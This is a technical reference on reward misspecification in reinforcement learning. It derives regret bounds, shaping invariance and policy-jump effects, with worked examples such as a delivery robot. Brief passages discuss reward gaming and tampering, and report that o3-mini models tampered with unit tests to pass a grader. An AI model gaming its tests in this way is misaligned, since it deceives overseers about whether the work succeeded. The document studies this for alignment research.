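# Rewards as intended utility plus bounded error: what the assumption guarantees and where it fails

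## What does it mean to write a reward as intended utility plus a bounded error?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial agent to do what its designer intends. One common way to formalise the problem is to assume that the designer has a score in mind for everything the agent might do, that the agent maximises a second score, called the reward, and that the two scores never differ by more than a fixed amount. This amount limits how wrong the reward can be, and proofs can use it as a quantity.

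### Agents, rewards and returns

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a loop over discrete time steps. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement, and receives an observation of its environment and a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called a policy, which may include some randomness. Its objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the simplest version of the theory, a state describes the agent's situation completely, and the reward depends only on the current state s and the action a.

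A delivery robot with two states illustrates all of this. At the depot, with a parcel on board, it can drive to the recipient's door or wait. At the door, it can ring and hand the parcel over, or drop it on the step. Either action returns it to the depot with a new parcel. The designer wants parcels handed to people and considers a parcel on the step nearly as good. The intended utility, U, encodes these preferences. The robot maximises a reward, R, based on a sensor that registers an empty cargo bay, with small penalties for driving and for time spent at the door, and a small bonus for saving battery.

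| State | Action | Next state | U | R | R − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | drive | Door | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Depot | wait | Depot | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Door | hand over | Depot | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Door | drop | Depot | 0.85 | 0.95 | +0.10 |

To compare policies, we add up the scores over time, usually multiplying a score k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The total is the return. With γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the robot in effect looks about ten steps ahead. Theorists call this sum the effective horizon.

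Suppose the robot starts at the depot and always drives and hands over. In U it earns 0, then 1 with weight 0.9, and this repeats every two steps with a further factor of 0.81, so its return is 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. If it always drives and drops, its return in U is 0.9 × 0.85/0.19, or about 4.03. The order is reversed in R, where handing over gives (−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.90)/0.19 = 4.00 and dropping gives (−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95)/0.19, or about 4.24. The designer would choose the first policy and a robot that maximises R follows the second, even though no entry in the last column of the table is larger than a tenth.

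### The decomposition and where its content lies

In symbols, the assumption is

R(s,a) = U(s,a) + e(s,a), with |e(s,a)| ≤ κ for every state s and every action a.

Here e is the error and κ the error bound. For the robot, κ = 0.1.

The idea of such a gap is older than the formula. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes misspecification as the gap between an ideal specification, which the designer intended, and a design specification, which the designer implemented. Specification there includes the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward, so e measures only the reward's part of the gap. Few people expect that part to be zero. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with commercial contracts, whose drafters cannot think of every contingency or write down everything they care about, and concludes that misspecified rewards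 are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The equation R = U + e holds for any R and any U, because one can define e as R − U. Even a reward for setting fire to parcels equals the intended utility plus a very large error. Saying that some bound on the error exists adds nothing either. If U and R both lie between 0 and 1, then e lies between −1 and 1 whatever the designer did. The assumption's content is entirely in the claim that the bound κ is small everywhere and small compared with U.

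The error bound κ is meaningful only relative to the range of U, so a paper that reports κ without that range gives little information about how well the reward matches U. If U runs from 0 to 100, an error of 0.1 is a thousandth of the range, and the reward is nearly perfect. If U runs from 0 to 0.1, the same κ = 0.1 allows the reward R = 0.1 − U, which completely reverses U's ranking of states and actions. This reward satisfies the bound because its error, 0.1 − 2U, always lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

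Some definitions of alignment don't depend on scale. *ARCANE* (2025), a framework in which a manager agent passes a stakeholder's preferences on to worker agents, counts a proxy as functionally aligned if it ranks outcomes in the same order as the stakeholder's true utility. This needs no units, but a proxy that meets the definition can still lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. For example, if three outcomes are worth 0, 0.6 and 1, a proxy equal to the square of the utility preserves their order. Given a choice between 0.6 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 1, a maximiser of expected utility takes the certain outcome (0.6 against 0.5), while a maximiser of the expected proxy gambles (0.5 against 0.36). Such choices depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and a bound such as κ constrains sizes.

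A small κ guarantees that the reward stays close to the intended utility, but a reward with a large κ can still lead to the intended behaviour. If R equals U plus 5 at every state and action, then e is 5 everywhere, yet in a task that never ends every policy's return rises by the same 5/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. (In a task that the agent can end early, the constant does matter, because longer runs collect more of it.) Likewise, R = 10U has large errors but the same best policies as U.

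The words "for every state and action" make the assumption a uniform bound. Suppose the robot's arm can also throw the parcel over the garden fence. The designer gives this a utility of 0, but the reward is 0.97 because the sensor detects that the cargo bay emptied very quickly. The error bound for the whole robot then rises from 0.1 to 0.97, even if the robot has never thrown anything. The average error over its deliveries so far would not change. Leike and colleagues likewise want learned rewards to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, both to draw it towards good courses of action it has not tried and to keep it away from bad ones.

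The assumption is also local to a single step and a single agent. It limits the error on each state and action but does not specify what those errors add up to over a run. It compares one agent's reward with what the designer intended for that agent, and does not address the joint result when many agents act together. The rest of this reference uses "local alignment" for the assumption in this per-step, per-agent form.

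### One shared utility, or one for each task

It is clear what U refers to when there is a single agent, but with several agents, the phrase "each agent's reward is its intended utility plus a small error" has two readings, and authors do not always say which they mean.

In the shared-utility reading, one function U describes what the designer wants from the whole group, and agent i maximises R_i(s,a) = U(s,a) + e_i(s,a). The action a is a joint action, with one entry for each agent, so an agent's error may depend on what the others do. This is the natural reading for a team. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) loosely defines multi-agent systems as agents that interact in a common environment to achieve a shared goal, and notes that earlier multi-agent systems in machine learning assumed aligned objectives, which corresponds to κ = 0 here.

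In the separate-task reading, each agent has its own intended utility U_i, and R_i(s,a) = U_i(s,a) + e_i(s,a). If a second robot loads the parcels, the designer could score both robots on whether parcels reach the recipient intact, which is the shared-utility reading. The designer could instead score the loader on parcels loaded per hour and the driver on parcels handed over. Every e_i might then be zero while the parcels arrive broken, because neither score includes care with fragile goods. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in groups of language-model agents, where a manager splits a task among sub-agents and constraints it leaves out of a sub-task tend to disappear.

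So the separate-task reading needs a further premise that connects the task utilities to the overall goal. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) supplies one for agents that each learn from the reward for their own segment of the work. It assumes that, for every policy, the expected value of the combined segment rewards is within a constant α of the expected overall reward. This α measures how well the work was divided, and a small κ gives no reason to expect a small α.

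### Three published versions

Leike and colleagues use an early, informal version of the assumption. Their research programme rests on the premise that a system can learn user intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy", but they do not define that accuracy or say where it must hold. Later papers do so in three different ways.

The version closest to the formula above comes from game theory. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies Markov games, in which several players act at once, each receives a payoff at every step, and the joint action influences the next state. The paper calls such a game a perturbed Markov team game if player i's payoff can be written as u_i(s,a) = r(s,a) + ξ_i(s,a), where r is the team's common interest and the size of ξ_i is at most κ at every state and joint action. This is local alignment in the shared-utility reading, with r as U and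 u_i as R_i. Here ξ_i represents a player's own preference rather than a designer's mistake, but the mathematics is the same. The definition does not fix a range for r, so a value of κ means little until the reader supplies a scale. The paper's theorems bound how far the group can stray from behaving as a team, in terms of κ and γ.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the assumption for a single agent that rewrites its own harness, meaning the prompts, code, tools and connecting logic around a fixed language model. The agent proposes changes, and a validation rule adopts those that raise expected reward. The paper's guarantees therefore concern expected reward, and they carry over to what the designer wanted only where one can bound the discrepancy. The paper does this with a condition called uniform reward fidelity, which requires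 that reward and ideal utility both lie in [0,1] and differ by at most ε_tar for every pair of a task and an outcome. Because the condition applies to finished outcomes, an error enters once per task, whereas in a perturbed team game it can enter at every step. The condition also covers every agent, including those that self-modification has yet to produce. This helps the proof but is demanding in practice, since the reward has to be accurate to within ε_tar even for outcomes that no current version of the agent can bring about.

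Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) need only a much weaker condition in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, first circulated in 2025. A human user consults k AI systems, each with its own utility U_i, before choosing an action a without knowing the true state y of the world. (Their U_i corresponds to R_i here, and the user's utility u_A corresponds to U.) Approximate market alignment holds if there are non-negative weights w_i that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that the weighted average Σ w_i U_i(a,y) plus c is within ε of u_A(a,y) for every a and y. No single system's utility has to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

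Their example is a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Suppose there are three companies, each treatment is a drug from exactly one of them, and each model adds 0.3 to the doctor's own score for its sponsor's drugs. Suppose also that the doctor's scores go no higher than 0.7, so that everything stays within [0,1]. The plain average of the three models then gives every drug a bonus of exactly 0.1, which the constant c = −0.1 removes, so ε is zero. This cancellation depends on every treatment being sold by one of the companies. If bed rest is also an option and no company sells it, the average undervalues it by 0.1 relative to the drugs, and the best choice of c leaves ε at 0.05.

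| | Condition | What has to be close to the intended utility | Where the bound applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | u_i = r + ξ_i, with size of ξ_i at most κ | each player's payoff | every state and joint action, at each step |
| Cai and colleagues | reward and ideal utility differ by at most ε_tar | the one reward function | every task and finished outcome |
| Collina and colleagues | Σ w_i U_i + c is within ε of u_A | some weighted average of the agents | every user action and condition of the world |

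Local alignment with a shared utility implies approximate market alignment. If every R_i is within κ of U, then for any weights that sum to 1, |Σ w_i R_i − U| = |Σ w_i (R_i − U)| ≤ Σ w_i κ = κ, so the market condition holds with c = 0 and ε = κ. The converse is false, as the drug company example shows. The weaker market condition constrains only some mixture of the agents' rewards, so showing that the user gets a good result takes a further argument about competition between the agents.

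### What the formula takes for granted

Writing U(s,a) assumes that U has one definite value for each state and action, against which R's error can be measured. *Alignment of Language Agents* makes the weaker assumption that the designer intended something. The formula also requires that intention to be expressed as numbers, but *Expectation Alignment* (2024) disputes that there is a "true" human reward function.

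The notation also requires the state to record everything U depends on. If the recipient has asked the robot never to ring twice in one evening, the value of ringing depends on whether the robot has already rung that evening, so "at the door" leaves out something the state needs to include. One can add the missing facts to the state, or go as far as Leike and colleagues, whose policies depend on the entire history of actions and observations. However, a bound for every state must then hold in far more cases.

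R must also be a fixed function. Leike and colleagues report that people who give rewards in person tend to make them depend on the agent's current policy, so the same action in the same state may receive different rewards at different times. They also distinguish reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The formula easily represents gaming as the agent exploiting a large positive e, but it can represent tampering only if the state includes the process that computes the reward.

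Another premise is that the agent maximises R. Leike and colleagues call the failure of this premise the reward-result gap, the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward its behaviour suggests it is optimising. If training stalls, or the agent explores too little to find the best policy, a reward with no error can still produce behaviour that nobody wanted. The agent must also maximise R using the designer's discount factor. A robot trained with γ = 0.5 effectively looks two steps ahead. If its designer cares about the next hundred steps, the best policy under γ = 0.5 may not be the best one for the designer, even when e is zero everywhere.

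## How much can one agent lose if the error is bounded?

If R and U never differ by more than κ, an agent that maximises R perfectly earns at most 2κ/(1−γ) less intended utility than it could have. The proof is short and requires almost no assumptions about the environment, so the bound holds for both the two-state delivery robot and systems with too many states to list.

### One policy, two scores

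Fix a policy π and a starting state. Let V_U(π) be the policy's value in U, meaning the return it can expect when U supplies the scores, and let V_R(π) be its value in R. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so it passes through the same states and actions with the same probabilities. At step t the two scores differ by e(s_t,a_t). Therefore

V_R(π) − V_U(π) = the expected value of e(s_0,a_0) + γe(s_1,a_1) + γ²e(s_2,a_2) + …

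Each error lies between −κ and κ, and the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This gives the value-difference bound:

|V_R(π) − V_U(π)| ≤ κ/(1−γ) for every policy π.

For the delivery robot, with κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a policy's values in U and R can differ by at most 1. Driving and handing over is worth 4.74 in U and 4.00 in R, a difference of 0.74. Driving and dropping is worth 4.03 in U and 4.24 in R, a difference of 0.21.

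### The cost of maximising the wrong reward

Regret is the intended utility lost by following the agent's policy instead of the best one for U. Let π_R be the best policy for R and π_U the best policy for U. Then:

V_U(π_R) ≥ V_R(π_R) − κ/(1−γ), by the value-difference bound;

V_R(π_R) ≥ V_R(π_U), because no policy beats π_R in R;

V_R(π_U) ≥ V_U(π_U) − κ/(1−γ), by the value-difference bound again.

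Combining these gives V_U(π_R) ≥ V_U(π_U) − 2κ/(1−γ), so the regret is at most 2κ/(1−γ). *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) proves the same bound for agents whose utility depends on the whole history of the run. If training stops early and leaves the agent δ short of the best possible value under R, the bound grows by δ.

The robot's regret is 4.74 − 4.03 = 0.71, well below the limit of 2. Regret would reach the limit only if R were too high by the full κ on every step of the chosen route and too low by the same amount on every step of the best route. That can't happen here because the two routes share the drive, and the error on a shared step cancels.

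Now take U between 0 and 1, κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The regret is at most 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. A perfect score at every step would give a return of 1/0.01 = 100, so the agent loses at most 2% of the maximum. Changing the horizon does not change this percentage:

| γ | Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Largest regret with κ = 0.01 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
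| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The regret and the highest return the reward scale allows both grow in proportion to the horizon, so their ratio is always 2κ. But the best policy in a task may earn much less than the scale allows. If it earns only 3, a loss of 2 is most of what the agent could have earned.

When a task has no natural discount factor, designers compare policies by their long-run average score per step. A policy's average in R differs from its average in U by its average error, which lies between −κ and κ. The same argument, with κ in place of κ/(1−γ), shows that the best policy for R loses at most 2κ per step. Over T undiscounted steps, the limit is 2κT. The robot averages 0.5 per step in U when it hands parcels over and 0.425 when it drops them, so dropping them loses 0.075 per step, which is within the limit of 0.2.

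Nobody can improve the factor of 2 without further assumptions. Suppose an agent chooses between two loops at its first step and stays in the chosen loop forever. Each step, including the first, has a utility of 0.51 in the north loop and 0.49 in the south loop. The reward is 0.01 too low in the north loop and 0.01 too high in the south loop, so it is 0.50 in both and the agent is indifferent. If the agent goes south, it loses 0.02 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.02/0.01 = 2, which equals the bound. The agent can lose almost as much without a tie. If the south loop's utility is 0.491 instead, its reward is 0.501, so the agent strictly prefers south and loses 1.9.

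### Why reward errors add up only linearly

A loss of 2κT grows in proportion to the length of the task, T. Small errors in sequential decisions can lead to much larger losses. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied agents that learn by copying an expert's actions, and derived a regret bound that grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound for a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. If the agent picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

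*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal explanation. The copy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If that mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, it may not recover for the rest of the run, for a loss of T − t + 1. With ε = 0.001, summing over t gives an expected loss of about 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and about 18.8 for a task of 200 steps, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. By contrast, a reward error of κ = 0.001 causes a loss of at most 0.2 over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200.

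The difference comes from the dynamics, the rule that determines which state follows an action. A wrong action changes the next state and, through it, every later state. If R instead overrates an action at step 3 by 0.001, the score for that step is wrong by 0.001, but the error doesn't change which state a given policy reaches at step 4, because the dynamics don't depend on R.

A wrong reward can lead the agent into a pit from which it never escapes, but the uniform bound limits the damage because it also holds inside the pit. Suppose U is 0 forever once the agent falls in. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the reward inside is at most 0.01 per step, so the pit is worth at most 1 in R. A policy that stays outside and earns more than 2 in U earns more than 1 in R, so the agent prefers it to the pit. An imitator's error rate is measured only on the states the expert visits, so it doesn't limit the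 loss in other states.

The same contrast appears when the error is in a model of the world. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, compares a policy's value in a real environment with its value in a model that gets both the rewards and the dynamics slightly wrong. As *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) states it, the two values differ by at most

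ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²),

where ε_R is the largest reward error and ε_T measures the error in the probabilities of the next state. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, the reward term is 1 and the dynamics term is 49.5, out of a possible 100. With γ = 0.9 the terms are 0.1 and 0.45, out of a possible 10. A tenfold longer horizon keeps the reward term at 1% of the maximum and raises the dynamics term from 4.5% to 49.5%. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error is not severe compared with model error and leaves it out of its later bounds.

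The dynamics term can exceed the largest possible loss. At γ = 0.999 it is 4,995, although no two values can differ by more than 1,000. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* criticises the standard formula for overshooting in this way when ε_T is larger than 1−γ. The reward term doesn't have this problem. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a different dynamics term for deterministic environments, which depends on how quickly small displacements grow, but its reward term is also the largest reward error divided by 1−γ.

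Quadratic growth isn't inevitable in imitation learning either. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that if the expert could recover from any single mistake while losing at most u, and the copy errs with probability ε in the states it visits itself, then over T steps the copy loses at most uTε more than the expert. With u = 3, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 0.3. Their algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) lets the copy act, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the copy reached, and trains the copy on the answers.

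*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) obtains linear growth from the expert's recorded behaviour alone. The copy is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The result requires a deterministic expert and a copy that uses the same parameters at every step. If the copy may use a separate rule for each step, growth is quadratic again, consistent with the finding in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that no algorithm avoids quadratic growth without extra assumptions. For reward error, linear growth requires only the uniform bound.

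### When behaviour does not change at all

A bound on regret still allows the agent to behave differently from what the designer wanted, as long as doing so loses little intended utility. If the best action in each state is better than the alternatives by a wide enough margin, the agent is guaranteed to choose it.

Let Q_U(s,a) be the return in U from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for U, and define Q_R(s,a) in the same way for R. By the value-difference bound, the returns in R and U from any given continuation after a differ by at most κ/(1−γ). The highest achievable returns, Q_R(s,a) and Q_U(s,a), therefore also differ by at most κ/(1−γ).

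Now suppose that in every state the best action beats the next best by more than 2κ/(1−γ) in Q_U. The error can lower the best action by κ/(1−γ) and raise a rival by κ/(1−γ), which is not enough to close the gap. The best action for U is still the best for R, in every state, and the agent does exactly what the designer wanted. (If several actions tie for best, the margin that matters is the one over the best of the rest.)

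This condition also cannot be weakened in general. In the two-loop example, going north beats going south by 2, which equals 2κ/(1−γ), but the two tie under the reward.

For a particular task, the condition can be much stricter than necessary. At the door, handing over the parcel is the robot's best action and is worth 0.15 more than dropping it. The condition requires 20κ to be below 0.15, so κ must be below 0.0075. But both actions return the robot to the depot, so later rewards don't affect the choice between them. The error can reverse that choice only if it raises the reward for dropping, relative to handing over, by more than 0.15 in that step. This can't happen if κ is below 0.075. The robot drops parcels because its actual κ is 0.1.

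The condition is also hard to meet at long horizons. With U between 0 and 1, κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the margin must exceed 2 in every state. If the agent can undo a poor action on the next step, it loses at most two steps' worth of utility, which is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 with discounting. The margin over that action is then too small, and the condition fails. With these figures, the guarantee covers only tasks in which no poor action can be undone on the next step.

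Large errors may do no harm if the best action still ranks first. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) proves a result of this kind for agents that estimate rewards using a model too simple to fit them. In its smallest example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions worth 20 and 18. The agent's model assumes that the actions are worth 3θ and θ, where θ is a single adjustable number, but no θ gives both true values. The fit that minimizes the larger of the two errors gives 28.5 and 9.5, which is wrong by 8.5 on each action, although the true values are only 2 apart. Yet a least-squares fit puts θ between 6.7 and 18 whatever mixture of data the agent collects, and the model ranks the better action first for any positive θ.

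Swapping the true values shows how much the outcome depends on luck. If the actions are worth 18 and 20, the error of the closest fit rises only slightly, to 10.5, but the model now ranks the worse action higher no matter how much data the agent gathers.

Banerjee and Gopalan describe exactly which sets of true rewards are safe in this sense for linear models. For sets safely inside that region, they prove that the total regret of two standard learning algorithms grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero. They extend the idea to tasks with several steps, where fitted Q-iteration finds the optimal policy with high probability if the fitted values still rank the best action highest at every stage. These conditions do not depend on the size of the misfit.

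These theorems do not replace the 2κ/(1−γ) condition, because their agents learn from true (if noisy) rewards through a poor model, whereas an agent under local alignment has the wrong reward. They do support the idea behind the condition, that behaviour depends on which action ranks highest. Checking whether a task is safe in the theorems' sense requires the true rewards, or at least a good deal of knowledge about them.

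### Large errors that change nothing

Large errors other than constants and positive rescaling can also leave the best policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a much larger family of harmless changes, called potential-based shaping. Each state s is assigned a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from state s to state s′. Practitioners use shaping to guide an agent towards a goal so that it learns faster.

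To see why it is harmless, add up the extra reward over a run:

(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + γ²(γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)) + …

The term γΦ(s_1) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later intermediate term. After n steps only γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_0) is left, and γⁿΦ(s_n) shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. Every policy's value from s_0 therefore changes by −Φ(s_0), and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, notes that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies for the same reason.

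Here is the delivery robot with a reward that equals U plus shaping, using Φ = 0 at the depot, Φ = 10 at the door and γ = 0.9:

| State | Action | U | Shaping | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | drive | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 | 9 |
| Depot | wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door | hand over | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Door | drop | 0.85 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9.15 |

This reward gives +9 for setting off and −9 for a successful delivery. Its κ is 10, so the regret bound is 2 × 10/0.1 = 200, although the best policy is worth only 4.74. From the depot, driving and handing over is worth (9 − 0.9 × 9)/0.19 = 4.74 in R, driving and dropping is worth (9 − 0.9 × 9.15)/0.19 = 4.03, and waiting forever is worth 0. These values are exactly the same in U, so the regret is zero. A run that starts at the door is worth 10 less in R than in U under every policy.

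Bonuses that do not come from a potential can be much smaller and still change which behaviour is best. In Klassen's example, a cyclist loses 1 for every step and earns 100 at the goal, with no discounting. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the cyclist earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Shaping with a potential that rises by 3 per step adds the same bonus on the way forward but subtracts 3 on the way back. The two steps then earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus. Klassen also cites a real case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, a bonus must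 sum to zero around every closed loop to be harmless.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state adds 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 to each reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, where a run ends. A potential of −50 everywhere breaks this rule in a task that can end, so adding a constant may change behaviour in such a task.

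Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any change to the reward other than positive rescaling and shaping may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one knows more about the environment. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes are harmless when the environment is known, and there are more of them. For example, a designer could change the reward for dropping a parcel from 0.85 to −1,000. The error is enormous, but it only makes an inferior action look worse, so the robot still hands parcels over. Unlike shaping, such a change is harmless only because of which actions are best in that environment, so it may stop being harmless if the dynamics change.

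The error bound κ can overstate the possible loss by any amount. Regret depends on R only through which policies are optimal for it, and positive rescaling and shaping don't change those policies. A designer can therefore compute the bound for any rescaled or shaped version of R and keep the smallest result. If R = U + 5, for example, the closest version is U itself, so the bound is zero.

Shaping does not help with the robot's original reward, which has errors of −0.10 on handing over and +0.10 on dropping. Both actions start at the door and end at the depot, so any potential shifts their errors by the same amount and they stay 0.2 apart. At least one error must therefore have a magnitude of 0.1 or more, so κ cannot fall below 0.1. Because the gap of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 by which the designer prefers handing over, no potential will stop the robot from dropping parcels.

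## How can a small error at each step lead to very different behaviour?

Behaviour can be "very different" in three ways. The agent may take different actions, lose a large total amount of intended utility, or lose a large share of the utility it could have had. We can distinguish these using two examples, one with two roads and one with a single task. As with the north and south loops in the previous section, the agent chooses a road once and stays on it forever. In the single task, finishing is worth 1 and ends the run, while idling is worth nothing and delays the end. The reward is too low by κ on the north road, and too high by κ on the south road and for idling.

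| Example | U | κ | γ | Best return in U | Regret bound | Actual loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equal roads | north 0.9000, south 0.8999 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 90 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Unequal roads | north 0.900, south 0.881 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 900 | 20 | 19 | 2.1% |
| Single task | finish 1, idle 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 100% |

On the near-equal roads, the agent goes south and visits none of the states that the designer's preferred policy would have visited, yet it loses almost nothing. On the unequal roads, it loses 19 units, which may matter a lot if a unit is a parcel or a patient, but it keeps 98% of what it could have earned. In the single task, it loses only 1 unit, but that is everything it could have earned.

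If U lies between 0 and 1, the return can be at most 1/(1−γ), so the regret bound of 2κ/(1−γ) is a fraction 2κ of that maximum. In the roads example, the best policy comes close to the maximum, so a bound that is a small fraction of the maximum is also a small fraction of the best policy's return. In the single-task example, the maximum is 100, but no policy can earn more than 1. The bound of 4 is therefore 4% of the maximum but four times what the agent could have earned.

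Percentages of this kind also depend on the arbitrary zero point of U. It is safer to compare the loss with the gap in utility between the best policy and whatever the designer would call failure. In the rest of this section, "the stake" means that gap.

### Near-ties

When two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error can determine which one the agent chooses. Suppose actions a and b tie for best in some state, and the designer adds a bonus δ to the reward for b in that state. An agent that always chooses a there never collects the bonus, so its return stays the same. Choosing b and then continuing as before earns at least δ more. So b is strictly better, however small δ is, and it may lead to states the agent would never have reached through a.

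Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that such jumps occur in a broad class of problems and applies the result to language models. A small change in the reward changes the best achievable value only slightly, but it can change the policy completely. For example, an agent that picks each of ten tied actions with probability 10% will pick one of them with certainty after an arbitrarily small bonus. If the best action is unique in every state, and remains unique under all nearby rewards, there is no jump. (When several agents act together, one agent's jump can set off others, which the section on shared utility takes up.)

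Xu argues that language models often face ties, because many words can continue a sentence equally well. Rewarding only the final answer creates more ties, since every chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same score.

A jump loses little utility if the actions are also nearly tied in U. If the designer cares which one the agent picks, a reward that scores them equally has a larger error. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 with sound reasoning and 0.6 with invented reasoning, and the reward is 1 for both. Whatever constant is added to the reward, its error is at least 0.2, half the difference in utility. Several failures that Xu discusses are of this kind. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to tamper with unit tests because the grader only checked whether the tests passed. That reward was wrong by the full value of a working program, so the case provides little evidence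 about small errors.

Xu also reports an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. Two training runs used the same data and differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model, one of three reward models used. The resulting models scored quite differently on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. A modification that is slight on average may be large for particular answers, and Xu notes that training noise also causes variation between runs. Xu acknowledges that the theory's predictions still lack systematic quantitative tests.

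Designers can smooth out the jumps by rewarding the agent for acting more randomly, a method called entropy regularisation. The best policy then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's long-run value, including the reward for randomness, and α is a temperature that the designer sets. Xu proves that a reward change of κ then shifts at most κ/(2α(1−γ)) of the probability in any state. With κ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5% at α = 1 and 50% at α = 0.1.

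A higher temperature α also makes the agent take worse actions more often. Given two actions whose long-run values differ by 1, it picks the worse one 27% of the time at α = 1, but only about once in 22,000 choices at α = 0.1. A temperature high enough to prevent jumps can therefore reduce utility more than the jumps would.

Ties can also be useful. Xu discusses a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token (a word or part of a word) by which the answer misses a target length. An answer 100 tokens off loses 0.03, which is enough to break a tie between two correct answers but seldom enough to make a wrong one preferable. But the penalty adds up, and an answer 3,334 tokens off loses more than the reward for being correct.

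### Small mistakes that accumulate

In the single task, the reward for idling is too high by 0.02 per step. Finishing at once earns 1 in R, and idling forever earns 0.02/(1−γ), so idling forever is better once γ exceeds 0.98, which means an effective horizon of more than 50 steps. At γ = 0.99, idling forever earns 2. Idling for n steps and then finishing earns 2 − 0.99ⁿ, which keeps rising with n, so the agent never finishes.

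| γ | Effective horizon | Idling forever, in R | What the agent does | Loss in U | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.40 | finishes at once | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.67 | finishes at once | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | idles forever | 1 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | idles forever | 1 | 40 |

The agent goes from perfect behaviour to complete failure as γ crosses 0.98, although the error at each step stays the same. The bound always holds, but it is uninformative from γ = 0.96, where it reaches 1 and so permits the loss of the whole task. Between 0.96 and 0.98 the agent still finishes the task. The bound is too pessimistic there because it allows for errors at every step of both policies, but finishing ends the run, so there are no later steps where the reward could be wrong.

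Distant goals make the agent more sensitive to small errors in the reward. If the reward of 1 arrives only after T steps of unrewarded work, its discounted value is γᵀ, and a mistaken reward of (1−γ)γᵀ per step matches it. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.01 for a task the agent can finish at once, 0.0037 for one that takes 100 steps, and 0.0013 for one that takes 200.

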